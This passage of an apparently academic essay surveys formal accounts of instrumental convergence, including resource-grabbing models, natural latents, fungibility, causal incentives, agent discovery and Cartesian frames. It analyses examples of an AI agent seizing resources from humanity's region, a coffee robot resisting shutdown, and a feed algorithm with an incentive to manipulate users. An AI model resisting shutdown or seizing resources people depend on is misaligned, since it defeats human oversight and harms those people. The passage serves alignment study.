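"Resource" has a very broad meaning here. A furnace counts as one if owning it lets the agent turn ore into steel. Benson-Tilsen and Soares represent space travel with a region where the agent's actions have no effect until it has acquired and spent the right resources.

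A *strategy* lists the agent's actions and allocations until it stops, and it is *feasible* if no step needs resources that the agent lacks. Utility depends only on the final state and is a sum over regions, $U(s)=\sum_i U_i(s_i)$. The agent carries out a feasible strategy with the highest utility. It is *indifferent* to a region if $U_i$ is the same for all of that region's states, and whatever it does in such a region is purely instrumental.

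A *cheap lunch* is a series of actions in one region that never uses up resources and at some point yields new ones. If it needs no resources to start, it is a *free lunch*. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give building solar panels as an example of actions that recover the resources they use. Strictly, their definition excludes this example, because every step has to preserve resources and building a panel uses energy before the panel returns any.

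The main theorem concerns a region $i$ to which the agent is indifferent. Let $u$ be the highest utility the agent can get from the other regions without any resources from region $i$. Suppose that some strategy for the other regions is worth more than $u$, and that a cheap lunch in region $i$ supplies the extra resources for it without tying up any that are needed elsewhere. Then every optimal strategy takes new resources from region $i$, because a strategy that takes none gets at most $u$ from the other regions, and the agent can do better. If the agent does care about region $i$, but its utility there varies by at most $\Delta$, the conclusion still holds as long as the strategy for the other regions is worth more than $u+\Delta$.

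Their toy example, the Bit Universe, makes this easy to try with numbers. Every region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which yields one unit of energy and permanently ruins the bit, or use one unit of energy to flip a bit between 0 and 1. In this case there are two regions of four bits each. People live in the home region, where every bit is 1, and every bit in the other region is 0. The agent starts with no energy and values each 1 in the other region at 1 and each 1 in the home region at $w$.

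| Bits burned at home | Most 1s it can get in the other region | Total utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | $2+4w$ |
| 2 | 3 | $3+2w$ |
| 4 | 4 | $4$ |

If the agent burns nothing at home, it has to burn two bits of the other region to flip the remaining two. (Burning one or three bits at home is never better than burning one fewer.) An indifferent agent, with $w=0$, burns the whole home region and gets 4 instead of 2. In the theorem's terms, $u=2$ and $\Delta=4w$, so the agent raids the home region whenever $4>2+4w$, or $w<1/2$. The threshold is exact here, since an agent with $w$ above 1/2 leaves the home region alone.

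The agent leaves the home region alone only because that region already has the pattern the agent prefers. Suppose instead that the people have arranged their bits as 1010 and want to keep them that way, and that $w=2$. The agent now burns three bits in the other region, uses two units of energy to turn the home region into 1111, and uses the third to flip the remaining bit in the other region. So the people lose their pattern whether or not the agent cares about their region.

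Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer the physicist Frank Tipler, who argued that resources are so abundant that powerful agents will leave humanity alone. They reply that plentiful resources elsewhere are no reason to spare the Earth if stripping it yields more resources than it uses. The theorem supports this reply only when more resources would still help the agent achieve its goal. If the model had a third region of four ordered bits that the agent didn't care about, the agent could turn all of the other region into 1s without touching the home region. Then $u$ would already be 4, and the theorem would no longer apply. The agent would have no reason either to burn the home region or to spare it.

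Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the assumption of independent regions is unrealistic, because physics has no built-in borders. The assumption also rules out preferences that connect regions, such as wanting two of them to match. Regions affect each other only through the agent's resources. In Turner's divided universe, no resources can cross, so the agent has no reason to take resources from the other half. The agent in the Bit Universe isn't located in any region, so nothing can damage it or make it cleverer unless the modeller adds a special rule, such as one that removes all its useful actions once certain regions reach certain states. Benson-Tilsen and Soares consider such rules somewhat ad hoc, so their model handles resources better than it handles survival or self-improvement.

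One advantage of "take free lunches" as a definition is that one can recognise a free lunch without knowing the agent's utility function. Another is that the definition applies in every state of every universe of this kind, even though the available lunches differ because a bit can be burned only once. But the modeller decides what belongs to the set of resources and what each resource makes possible. Energy is useful in the Bit Universe because the rules make it useful. The model doesn't explain why things as different as money, energy and computing power serve as resources in the actual world.

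### What distant parts of the world respond to

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has proposed an explanation that starts from the fact that people can predict a great deal while knowing very little. They can predict where a tree will be tomorrow without knowing about the plasma in a distant star. On his account, unobserved noisy variables around any local system $X$ wipe out most of the information about it, so distant things depend only on a summary $f(X)$. A few microns away from a transistor on a chip, it matters whether the transistor is on or off, but not its exact voltage. A star's gravitational pull on far-off stars depends on its total mass, momentum and position.

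In an exchange about the proposal, Wentworth used billiard balls to explain why the details get lost. Predicting the balls' paths after many collisions requires knowing precisely how every ball started. Ignorance about even one ball makes the long-run paths look random.

Now let $Y$ be the distant part of the world that an agent cares about, and suppose that $X$ affects $Y$ only through $f(X)$. For any utility function $u$ over $Y$,

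$$\mathbb{E}[u(Y)\mid X=x] = \sum_y u(y)\,P(y\mid f(x)).$$

The right-hand side contains $x$ only inside $f(x)$. Two local states with the same summary are therefore equally good for *every* agent whose goals lie far away, and no measure over goals is necessary. Wentworth concludes that such agents will compete to control the same summaries, especially those with far-reaching effects.

But the equation only identifies the differences that these agents will ignore. Two of them may both care whether the transistor is on, but one may want it on and the other off. Convergent values on Bostrom's list have a direction, since agents with different goals want more money. To show that a summary has a direction, we need a reason why some of its values are better than others for most goals.

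Wentworth supplies one by letting the distant thing be the agent's own future options. His example is a strategy game like *StarCraft*, in which players gather resources, put up buildings and send units around a map. The map is finite, so given enough time, a player can move units wherever they are needed, and their current positions don't affect what the player can do much later. A player can also move a building by tearing it down and rebuilding it, or replace lost units, by spending resources. In the long run, only resources limit the player. Wentworth suggests that we call things resources partly because present choices affect long-run options through them.

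In an MDP, he would let $X$ be the current state and define $f$ so that two states have the same summary if they leave the agent the same options in the far future. He adds that POWER should then increase with $f(X)$. Turner liked the analysis and commented that it predicts what resource-hungry behaviour will look like, because an agent will care about the resource-relevant summary only as far as it affects long-term options. Turner's own account goes in the opposite order, starting from POWER and explaining resources as the things that tend to increase it for an agent.

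The two explanations agree when one set of long-run options contains another, because then the larger set is at least as good for every goal. When neither contains the other, $f(X)$ takes two different values and the account doesn't rank the sets. POWER ranks them only given a distribution over goals, as one would expect from Tarsney's result about unrankable option sets.

Whether resources exist in this sense also depends on how much an agent can undo. If a player could reverse every move and recover everything it used, all states would leave the same long-run options and $f(X)$ would never change, so the player would have nothing to gather or lose. Resources matter in the strategy game because the player can move units back to where they were but can't always recover what the move used up.

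Not every possible world has useful summaries. Wentworth imagines a universe that behaves like a cryptographic hash function, where changing one bit of the input changes the output beyond recognition. Any prediction there would require near-perfect knowledge of everything, so agents with distant goals would have no small set of summaries to compete over. If his account is right, this kind of instrumental convergence depends on contingent features of worlds like ours and doesn't follow from rationality alone.

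### Natural latents

Wentworth assumes that different agents will find the same summary. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a theorem about when they must. A *latent variable* is an unobserved quantity that a model uses to explain observations, such as the bias of a die. Two agents, Alice and Bob, agree about the probabilities of two observable things, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them with different latent variables. Alice wants a guarantee that she can calculate her variable $\Lambda$ from Bob's, whichever latent variable Bob uses.

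A *natural latent* $\Lambda$ of the variables $X_1$ and $X_2$ satisfies two conditions. Mediation means that $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent once we know $\Lambda$, and redundancy means that we can work out $\Lambda$ from either variable alone. Temperature is the standard example. We can measure it from either of two well-separated chunks of a gas in equilibrium, and once we know it, the molecules in one chunk give no further information about those in the other.

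If Bob's variable also satisfies mediation, Alice is guaranteed that it determines her variable $\Lambda$ exactly when $\Lambda$ is a natural latent. If $\Lambda$ is a natural latent, redundancy makes it something that $X_1$ and $X_2$ have in common. Bob's variable must capture everything they have in common, so it determines $\Lambda$. Conversely, if Alice has this guarantee, $\Lambda$ must be a function of $X_1$, because Bob can choose $X_1$ as his variable, since it trivially explains its own connection with $X_2$. He can also choose $X_2$, so $\Lambda$ must be a function of $X_2$ too and therefore satisfies redundancy.

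One of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, which resembles the strategy game, is a random process with one part that almost certainly stays the same over a long period and another that gets so thoroughly mixed that its later state no longer depends on where it started. They expect the conserved part to be an approximate natural latent between the early and late states.

Suppose a player's stock of gold is equally likely to be high or low and has a 1% chance of switching between the two over the period, while the units end up in places unrelated to where they began. Let $\Lambda$ be the initial stock. Given the late state, about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about $\Lambda$ remain. Wentworth and Lorell's error bound is the mediation error (zero here) plus twice the redundancy error, so given Bob's variable, at most about 0.16 bits of uncertainty about Alice's remain, out of 1 bit in total.

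The theorem also holds for a broader kind of approximate natural latent if every latent of that kind can be replaced with one that each observation nearly determines. In *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that such a replacement always exists. They later found a fatal flaw, withdrew the proof in a note on the online version of *Natural Latents*, and posted a new one in August 2026.

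None of these results involves goals or resources. If each player has a coloured flag that never changes, the flag's colour is as good a natural latent as the gold, but it is no use to anyone. The gold is also a natural latent only while the player isn't spending it, although it is worth having because it can be spent. So Wentworth and Lorell have shown when agents must share a concept, given that they agree on what they observe and how to divide it up, but not that agents will want more of what the concept refers to.

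Wentworth and Lorell's ideas about instrumental goals are at an earlier stage. In 2025 they compared a cook who wants nothing except one chocolate cake with a chef who bakes a cake to help a restaurant succeed. The cook doesn't mind if the oven melts once the cake is done, but the chef has to leave eggs, clean plates and counter space for his colleagues. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that convergence may lie in such constraints, because many different goals require an agent not to ruin the same things. They also imagine an AI with no final goal that would only try not to interfere with anyone's convergent subgoals.

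A critic pointed out that the chefs cooperate because they all want the restaurant to succeed, so explaining the example may not require the idea of an instrumental goal. The example still shows that a resource can be useful for every agent's goal, and that this usefulness doesn't determine whether an agent will hoard the resource or share it. Wentworth and Lorell list formally defining an instrumental goal, including its implicit constraints, as an open problem.

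### Goals whose instances are interchangeable

In 2022 Benson-Tilsen approached the question by starting from goals. He defined the *motivator set* of an intermediate goal $G$ as the set of goals that $G$ could plausibly serve. The motivator set of growing crops, for example, includes eating them and selling them. A convergent instrumental goal would then be one with a large motivator set, where "large" again needs a measure.

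Benson-Tilsen points out that, under a literal reading of this definition, a goal can have a huge motivator set just by being broad. Nearly every purpose can be achieved in some way that fits the description "do something that involves the number 3, or electricity, or physical matter", yet that goal is useless as an instrumental goal. He answers that the instances of a convergent goal have to be interchangeable, so that any of them is about as useful for the larger goals as any other.

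Suppose there are ten goals and ten tools, and each tool serves only one goal, a different one for each tool. All ten goals are then in the motivator set of "have one of the ten tools", but a randomly chosen tool has only a one in ten chance of serving a randomly chosen goal. If the tools are instead ten identical coins, and any one coin can buy what any of the goals requires, the motivator set is the same but the chance is 100%.

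Benson-Tilsen distinguishes two ways in which instances of a goal can be interchangeable. A goal is *state-fungible* if it is easy to turn any instance into any other, and *use-fungible* if one instance can replace another in almost any strategy without further changes.

Pieces of gold of sufficient size and purity are use-fungible, because they all do the same jobs. They aren't state-fungible, because having one piece doesn't help you get another that is at the bottom of a distant river. Energy is state-fungible but not use-fungible. Butter can't charge a phone directly, and electricity can't feed you, but you can eat the butter and then crank a generator, converting some of the butter's energy into electricity.

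Benson-Tilsen's main requirement is that an agent who loses one instance of something and gains another can find a new strategy that uses about as many resources and works about as well. Either use-fungibility or state-fungibility is enough to meet it. The old strategy still works if the instances are use-fungible, and if they are state-fungible, the agent first converts what it has into what it needs.

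Agents can also make conversion easier. Suppose a group of people who need mechanical work and have plenty of coal build an engine. Now everyone who needs mechanical work has a use for coal, and everyone with coal has a reason to build more converters. Benson-Tilsen calls this a fungibility spiral and gives the history of energy technology as an example. A medieval farmer had little use for the general idea of energy, because his ox couldn't heat the house and the sun couldn't grind his wheat. So energy in general became a convergent goal partly because earlier agents built ways to convert particular kinds of it.

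*Canonicity* is the far end of the scale, where a thing has only one form, or very few. Benson-Tilsen thinks that some mathematical concepts come close to this, so that anyone who needs such a concept ends up with roughly the same one. He suggests that canonicity may combine interchangeability with instrumental convergence, but doubts that it is ever complete, even in mathematics.

When means are interchangeable, an agent's choice among them reveals little about its ends. A traveller who changes money into the local currency is probably about to buy something locally, because foreign notes wouldn't be accepted. If every currency were accepted everywhere, the currency a traveller carried would reveal much less about where they planned to spend it.

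Benson-Tilsen also compares subgoals to buses. If buses arrive at random, six minutes apart on average, only about 37% of them follow a longer gap than average, but those buses carry about 74% of the passengers. By the same reasoning, a subgoal found in one agent is likely to be one that many other agents also pursue for other reasons. He concludes that an agent could get most of the way to an unusual final goal while doing almost nothing that distinguishes it from more ordinary agents.

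His condition is strict enough to conflict with one of the better candidates for a general definition. "Keep more options" is convergent in the left/right example because two outcomes include the agent's favourite more often than one does. But someone who wants *a* can't replace a junction that leads to *a* or *b* with one that leads to *b* or *c*, and the example includes no way to convert one junction into the other. The instances of "have two options" are therefore not interchangeable. Tarsney deliberately defines Permuted Inclusion without regard to which outcomes an agent controls, whereas fungibility depends on which ones they are. Benson-Tilsen would probably accept this result, since he says that power and status are far less fungible between contexts than people tend to assume. So either having many options isn't a natural instrumental goal, or interchangeability is only one way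 a broad goal can avoid being arbitrary.

### Where the agent's position comes back in

None of these definitions refers to a particular state or list of actions, but each contains a word whose meaning varies with the agent's situation.

For Wentworth, that word is "far". The exact voltage of a transistor makes no difference to someone who wants the result of a calculation, but an engineer testing the chip may care about nothing else. Distance depends on more than space, because if the engineer publishes the measured voltage, people on other continents can respond to it, and it becomes part of the summary. What counts as noise also depends on what an agent knows. In the billiard-ball example, somebody with exact data on every ball could use details that are useless to everyone else. The equation above holds for every goal about $Y$ once $f$ is given, but $f$ depends on which surroundings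 and instruments, and whose knowledge, one has in mind.

Whether a resource is "easy to convert" depends on who is converting it. A person can get electricity from the bowl of butter only with a generator. Skill also matters. Benson-Tilsen observes that a beginner at carpentry can swap one kind of pine for another without noticing, while a master has more exact requirements but is better at adapting a design to different wood. How fungible wood is therefore depends on the carpenter as well as the wood. An agent's tools and skills are thus part of its position.

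The long-run action space depends on the starting state and the length of time considered. If the game ends in thirty seconds, the units' positions matter and a large stock of gold doesn't. Over a longer period, the starting state matters less to the extent that the agent can get from any state to any other, which is why the strategy game is a good example. In the left/right example, an agent that reaches *a* can never go back, and the summary of each position is the list of outcomes the agent can still reach from it, which is the same as the option set.

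Starting from the world explains why the same few things increase people's options in so many different positions, which the option-set definitions do not. Energy converts into other forms almost everywhere on Earth, and money buys things in most places where people live. Within that range, one can recommend gathering energy or money without knowing exactly where the agent is. The recommendation fails where these conversions fail, for instance on a desert island, where money buys nothing.

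The strategy game also keeps the player off the map, so the player can lose any unit and keep playing. A physical agent is made of the same matter and runs on the same energy that it uses as resources, so "the options it will have later" has no clear meaning without specifying which part of the world is the agent and what would count as it still existing.

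## Defining the agent's boundary before its instrumental goals

An instrumental goal is always some agent's goal. POWER, empowerment and option sets all assume an agent whose actions the modeller has already listed. If nothing in the physical world corresponds to that list, making the definition independent of the agent's position doesn't help much. Some researchers therefore first ask which part of the world is the agent, and what it means for that part to do one thing when it could have done another.

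### An agent that knows what it will do

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant argue for defining the agent's boundary first. Emmy, an agent who lives inside her environment, has no well-defined channels for actions and observations. One reason is that an environment much larger than Emmy may contain copies of her. If two robots run her program and have had the same experiences, Emmy may think she controls both or only one, depending on where she draws the boundary around herself.

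Where the boundary goes affects Emmy's option set. Suppose each of the two robots is about to press a red or a blue button. If the boundary goes around both robots, Emmy can bring about red–red or blue–blue. If it goes around only one robot, and the other will press blue, she can bring about red–blue or blue–blue. Neither set includes the other, though the robots and the buttons are the same in both cases.

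Emmy has trouble even without copies. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it cares only about money. It might work out what the ten is worth by conditioning on taking it:

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{ten}] = \sum_u u\,\frac{P(U=u,\ \text{ten})}{P(\text{ten})}.$$

But if the agent knows its own program well enough to be certain it will take the five, then $P(\text{ten})=0$ and the formula divides by zero.

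Replacing probabilities with proofs doesn't help. Suppose the agent knows its own source code and knows it will receive whichever bill it takes. It searches for a proof that taking the five would give it more than taking the ten. If it finds one, it takes the five; otherwise it takes the ten. Let *P* be the sentence "if I take the five I get five, and if I take the ten I get nothing". A proof of *P* would make the agent take the five. *P* would then be true, because its first half is correct and its second half has a false premise, which makes it true in standard logic. So the agent can prove that if *P* is provable, *P* is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a sentence can also prove the sentence. Given enough time to search, the agent therefore proves *P* and takes the five.

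Some uncertainty about its own behaviour does not guarantee that the agent will evaluate its alternatives correctly. It may be confident that it nearly always goes left, and reason that it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, in which case it would be insane and much else would go wrong too. An agent that reasoned like this at the start of the left/right example would go left for almost any goal, even though two of the three outcomes lie to the right. Its preference for left would come entirely from imagining the alternative badly, though it would look to an observer like a convergent instrumental goal.

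An outsider can avoid these difficulties by drawing a decision tree for Emmy with "take the five" and "take the ten" as its branches. The tree then reflects the outsider's judgement about what Emmy could have done and what would have followed. Demski and Garrabrant list how to make such judgements in general among the open problems of decision theory.

### Paths from a decision to utility

Causal models partly avoid the problem. They specify what would happen if someone set a variable from outside, so the modeller doesn't have to explain how the system itself would have come to behave differently. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) use them in *Agent Incentives* to define what an agent has reason to control.

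A *causal influence diagram* represents a decision problem as a network of variables joined by arrows, with no loops. Some variables are decisions, some are utilities, and the rest describe the world. An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the agent knows the variable's value when it decides. Every other arrow means causal influence.

In their main example, an algorithm chooses posts ($D$) to show to a user, and its utility ($U$) is the number of clicks. The posts affect the clicks directly, and also indirectly by influencing the user's opinions ($X$). To find out whether the opinions are a means for the algorithm, imagine that it could make one decision for its effect on $X$ and another for its effect on everything else. Write $U_{X_d}$ for the utility when $X$ takes the value that decision $d$ would have given it, while everything else follows from the decision the algorithm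 really makes. There is an *instrumental control incentive* on $X$ if every optimal policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid o] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid o],$$

where $o$ is what the agent has observed.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision allows such an incentive exactly when it contains a directed path from $D$ through $X$ to $U$. The user's opinions after seeing the posts lie on such a path. The user's original opinions don't, because no path leads to them from the algorithm's decision, even though the algorithm might get more clicks if it could choose them. A side effect with no path to $U$ doesn't qualify either, even if every optimal policy produces it. The designers can remove the incentive to manipulate the user by rewarding the algorithm for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences, because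 the path through the influenced opinions then no longer leads to $U$.

If the path is missing, no choice of probabilities and functions for the diagram produces the incentive. That includes every utility function that depends on the same variables, so the criterion can rule out an instrumental goal for a whole class of final goals at once. If the path is present, the theorem guarantees only that *some* choice produces the incentive, which is all "allows" means here. Most goals may not produce it, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the diagrams can't compare the strengths of different incentives.

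The left/right example also fits into such a diagram. Let the single decision be a complete plan, consisting of a first move and a choice between *b* and *c* in case the agent gets to the junction. Let $J$ record whether it gets there, and $O$ the outcome. Then

$$D \to J \to O \to U,$$

with another arrow from $D$ to $O$ for the choice at the junction. If the agent values the three outcomes differently, it has an instrumental control incentive on $J$ whatever its ranking. An agent that likes *b* best would lose if something kept it away from the junction, and an agent that likes *a* best would lose if something sent it there. This holds at both start states, so "control whether you reach the junction" depends neither on the goal nor on which side the junction is. But it has no direction. The definition uses $\neq$, so it treats seeking the junction and avoiding it alike, whereas a convergent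 instrumental goal is supposed to favour one of them.

### What an agent acts in order to cause

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) supply a direction by considering particular outcomes rather than variables. They define the intention with which an agent acts and count instrumental goals among the things an agent intends. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would have been just as good had it also been guaranteed to cause that outcome. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He would have no reason to start the fire if the money were coming anyway, so he intends to get the money. He would still start it if the car were going to burn anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

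In a world without chance, the formal definition goes as follows. The agent follows policy $\pi$, and the modeller supplies a *reference set* of policies it could have followed instead. Take a set $Y$ of variables and hold them at the values they have under $\pi$. The agent intends those values if there is some alternative $\hat\pi$ in the reference set for which

$$U(\pi) \;\le\; U(\hat\pi \text{ with } Y \text{ held fixed}),$$

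and no smaller part of $Y$ would do. The last condition excludes side effects, since otherwise one could add Alice's car to the insurance money and count both as intended. With chance in the picture, Ward and colleagues hold $Y$ fixed only in certain random circumstances, so that luck the agent couldn't influence doesn't count as something it intended.

Their example of an instrumental goal is a robot that fetches coffee. In a simplified version, the robot needs beans ($B$) and has to stay switched on ($S$) to get the coffee ($C$):

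$$D \to B \to C \to U, \qquad D \to S \to C \to U.$$

Somebody will try to switch the robot off. Its policy is to get the beans and resist being switched off. This policy gives it a utility of 1, and it gets 0 without coffee. Whether it intends to stay on depends on the alternatives. The table assumes the reference set contains just one policy.

| The only alternative | Utility with $S$ fixed | Utility with $B$ fixed | Utility with both fixed | Intends to stay on? |
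|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get the beans, allow shutdown | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| Do neither | 0 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| Leave the beans, resist shutdown | 0 | 1 | 1 | no |

In the last row the robot would have stayed on in any case, so staying on can't explain why it prefers its own policy. The robot, its goal and its behaviour are the same in all three rows. The definition therefore depends once again on a list of available actions, this time as the reference set.

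Ward and colleagues prove that intention requires the same directed path from decision through variable to utility, and that any diagram with this path has at least one model that contains an intention. But intention differs from a control incentive, which concerns what every optimal policy would gain or lose through a variable. Intention concerns why an agent chose its policy, and it depends on the agent's beliefs.

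Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition, which needs no utility variable. An observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system changes its policy. They prove that this definition agrees with the belief-based one if the system behaves optimally under every intervention and changes its policy only for a strict gain. They apply the test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which a coin normally lies at the right-hand end of the level. When experimenters put the coin directly in front of a trained agent, it still went to the end of the level, so getting the coin wasn't by itself its reason for going there. An agent trained with coins in many places changed course.

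Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. They told it to make a user say "banana" and explained that the user would do so only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 first tried to get the user to say "monkey", then moved on to "banana" once the user had said it. In another trial, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the definition has the awkward implication that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make the explosive. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have revealed to GPT-4 what the text was about, or changed how it weighed helpfulness against harm. The test is reliable only if the intervention guarantees the outcome and changes nothing else that matters to the system.

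An observer can sometimes identify what a system is trying to cause without knowing its final goal. But the behavioural test treats "monkey" and "banana" alike and doesn't determine which is the means.

### Finding agents by experiment

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses further interventions to separate means from ends, without assuming in advance which variables are decisions. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock can happen to be the right size to block a pipe completely, but it isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

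Their simplest example is a mouse on three squares in a row. It starts in the middle and chooses left or right. Because of ice, it moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, it finds the cheese with probability

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7,$$

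and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. Now somebody changes the ice so that the mouse slips three times out of four. The two numbers swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change will choose left. It would also switch if somebody moved the cheese.

To find out what the mouse wants for its own sake, the experimenters make whether it gets cheese independent of its position. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a means. Cheese is a final goal because the mouse still responds to changes in how it gets cheese, and getting cheese has no further effects in the model to cut off. This experiment distinguishes instrumental goals from final ones without a utility function specified in advance.

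The first stage of the general procedure varies one variable at a time, holding the others fixed, and records what responds. It then repeats this with the downstream links cut, to find which responses are for the sake of which variables. The second stage labels variables as decisions if their rules adapt for the sake of something downstream, and labels the variables for whose sake they adapt as utilities. Decisions and utilities connected in this way belong to the same agent.

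The procedure needs a lot of input. Someone has to list the variables, such as the mouse's choice and its position, and pair each with what Kenton and colleagues call a mechanism variable, which represents the rule that governs it. For the mouse's position, the mechanism variable is how slippery the ice is. The procedure then takes the probabilities of all these variables under every intervention, including interventions on the rules, and the system must be able to find out about the changes. To guarantee a correct answer, Kenton and colleagues assume, among other things, that agents maximise expected utility after every intervention and always break ties in the same way. Their definition of an agent therefore doesn't depend on one goal or environment, but their proof that the procedure finds agents assumes that any agents present are ideal maximisers.

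*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) makes the related criticism that the procedure finds an agent when the model includes mechanism variables but not when it omits them, even though the two models are essentially the same. The procedure also assumes that some of the variables represent agents' utilities. The paper instead proposes a definition for ordinary causal models, which gives a degree of goal-directedness rather than classifying something as an agent or not.

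Kenton and colleagues also count some systems as agents only when taken together with the process that created them. If somebody changes a heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat carries on as before, so it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. The same usually goes for systems that learn by trial and error, because most of them follow a fixed policy after training and won't adapt to a new environment unless somebody retrains them. On this account, a robot with a fixed policy can resist being switched off without being an agent that has staying on as an instrumental goal, since the agent may be the robot together with its training.

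### The same world in different tables

Causal diagrams still need a decision variable with a given set of values. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant objects to models that treat agent and environment as basic and don't allow switching between ways of dividing up the world. He instead starts with a set of possible worlds and then compares divisions between agent and environment.

Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, define a *Cartesian frame* over a set of worlds $W$ as a triple $(A, E, \cdot)$. $A$ is the set of things the agent can choose, $E$ is the set of states the environment can be in, and $a \cdot e$ is the world that results from $a$ and $e$ together. One can write a small frame as a table:

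| | $e_1$ | $e_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | $w_1$ | $w_2$ |
| $a_2$ | $w_3$ | $w_3$ |

In the slides *Cartesian Frames*, which share their title with the later paper, Garrabrant (2020) defines what such an agent can do. It can *ensure* a set of worlds if some row lies entirely inside the set, and *prevent* a set if some row lies entirely outside it. It *controls* a set that it can both ensure and prevent. The agent in the table can ensure $\{w_3\}$ by choosing $a_2$ and $\{w_1,w_2\}$ by choosing $a_1$, and so can ensure any set containing either of these. It can prevent $\{w_1\}$, $\{w_2\}$ and $\{w_1,w_2\}$ by choosing $a_2$, and $\{w_3\}$ by choosing $a_1$. So it controls $\{w_3\}$ and $\{w_1,w_2\}$, but not $\{w_1\}$, which it can prevent but not ensure.

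If $w_3$ is *a*, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are *b* and *c*, this is the left/right example with a coin flip at the junction determining whether *b* or *c* happens. If the agent decides at the junction instead, the table has a single column and three rows, one for each outcome. The worlds are the same, but the choice at the junction is now inside the agent's boundary. Garrabrant and colleagues call the agent in the first table a *subagent* of the agent in the second, as a sales department is a subagent of a corporation. They also have an operation for moving a choice across the boundary.

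### Comparing what two agents can do

A *morphism* relates two frames over the same worlds. From $C=(A,E,\cdot)$ to $D=(B,F,\star)$, it is a pair of functions, $g$ from $A$ to $B$ and $h$ from $F$ to $E$, such that

$$a \cdot h(f) = g(a) \star f \quad \text{for every } a \text{ in } A \text{ and } f \text{ in } F.$$

The agent of $C$ can thus act through the agent of $D$. It picks $a$, $D$'s agent carries out $g(a)$, and whatever $D$'s environment does, the result is one that $C$'s environment could also have produced. In the example, there is a morphism from the frame with the coin to the frame with the choice. The function $g$ sends "right" to "right, then *b*", and $h$ sends the single state of the second environment to the coin landing on *b*.

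$D$'s agent can ensure anything that $C$'s agent can ensure. If row $a$ lies inside a set $S$, then $g(a) \star f = a \cdot h(f)$ is in $S$ for every $f$, so row $g(a)$ also lies inside $S$. The same argument works for preventing. Garrabrant suggests reading a morphism from $C$ to $D$ as meaning that $D$'s agent is "at least as strong as" $C$'s.

This does give an ordering. Every frame has a morphism to itself, and one can chain two morphisms to get a third. The ordering involves no goals and no probabilities, and it applies to any two positions for which someone can write down tables over the same worlds. "Move to a position from which you are at least as strong" would then be a candidate for a position-independent instrumental goal. It even holds for every goal if agents judge each choice by its worst possible result. Let $u$ be any utility function. The worst result of $g(a)$ is also a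 possible result of $a$, so

$$\min_{f} u(g(a) \star f) \;\ge\; \min_{e} u(a \cdot e),$$

and an agent that maximises this minimum never loses by moving from $C$ to $D$.

An expected utility maximiser can lose by moving to a position that counts as stronger. Suppose an agent's only option in one position leads to $w_1$ or $w_2$, depending on the environment, while its only option in another position always leads to $w_1$. There is a morphism from the first position to the second, so the second counts as at least as strong. The agent can ensure $w_1$ in the second position but not in the first. But if it wants $w_2$, and thinks $w_2$ is likely in the first position, it will stay there. Frames contain no probabilities, so a position where an agent can guarantee more isn't necessarily one where it can get more of what it wants. Garrabrant and colleagues mention adding probabilities as future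 work.

The ordering also leaves many positions unranked. No morphism connects the dead end *a* with the junction in either direction, because the two tables have no world in common. One could relabel the worlds first, as Tarsney does with his option sets, but one would then have to prove that agents tend to prefer the stronger position after relabelling. Comparing the sets that each agent can ensure is a coarser test and ranks more pairs. For example, an agent with rows $(w_1,w_2)$ and $(w_3,w_4)$ can ensure the same sets as one with rows $(w_1,w_2)$ and $(w_4,w_3)$, but no morphism connects them.

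What an agent controls also depends on which environment states the modeller lists. Garrabrant describes an agent who knows the weather and decides whether to carry an umbrella, so it controls, for instance, whether it has one. He then adds a third environment state, in which a meteor strikes and the agent is never born. The meteor world is now possible whatever the agent chooses, so the agent can't ensure any set of worlds that excludes it or prevent any set that includes it. Controlling a set requires being able to do both, so the agent controls nothing. A modeller who leaves the meteor out gets a strictly stronger agent, and the size of the difference doesn't depend on how likely meteors are.

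Cartesian frames make it easy to move the agent's boundary, but they don't determine where it should be. Garrabrant and colleagues start from free choice among given acts. Swapping a frame's rows and columns, so that the environment's states become the rows and the agent's choices become the columns, produces another Cartesian frame, so the mathematics doesn't mark either side as the agent. Kenton and colleagues' test could help by checking which side would adapt if its choices had different effects, but it needs its own list of variables. In the AXRP podcast interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), Garrabrant discusses a later framework meant to describe cases such as two chess players who each respond to guesses about the other's next move, without building in "belief" or "agency" from the start.

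### Means that change the agent

Everyone cited so far treats the boundary as a problem for the definition. Nora Ammann thinks it might also change which instrumental goals are convergent. In *Why powerful instrumental reasoning is by default misaligned*, she argues that an agent outside its environment can judge a means only by its effects on the world, but an embedded agent must also consider how the means will affect its own future self.

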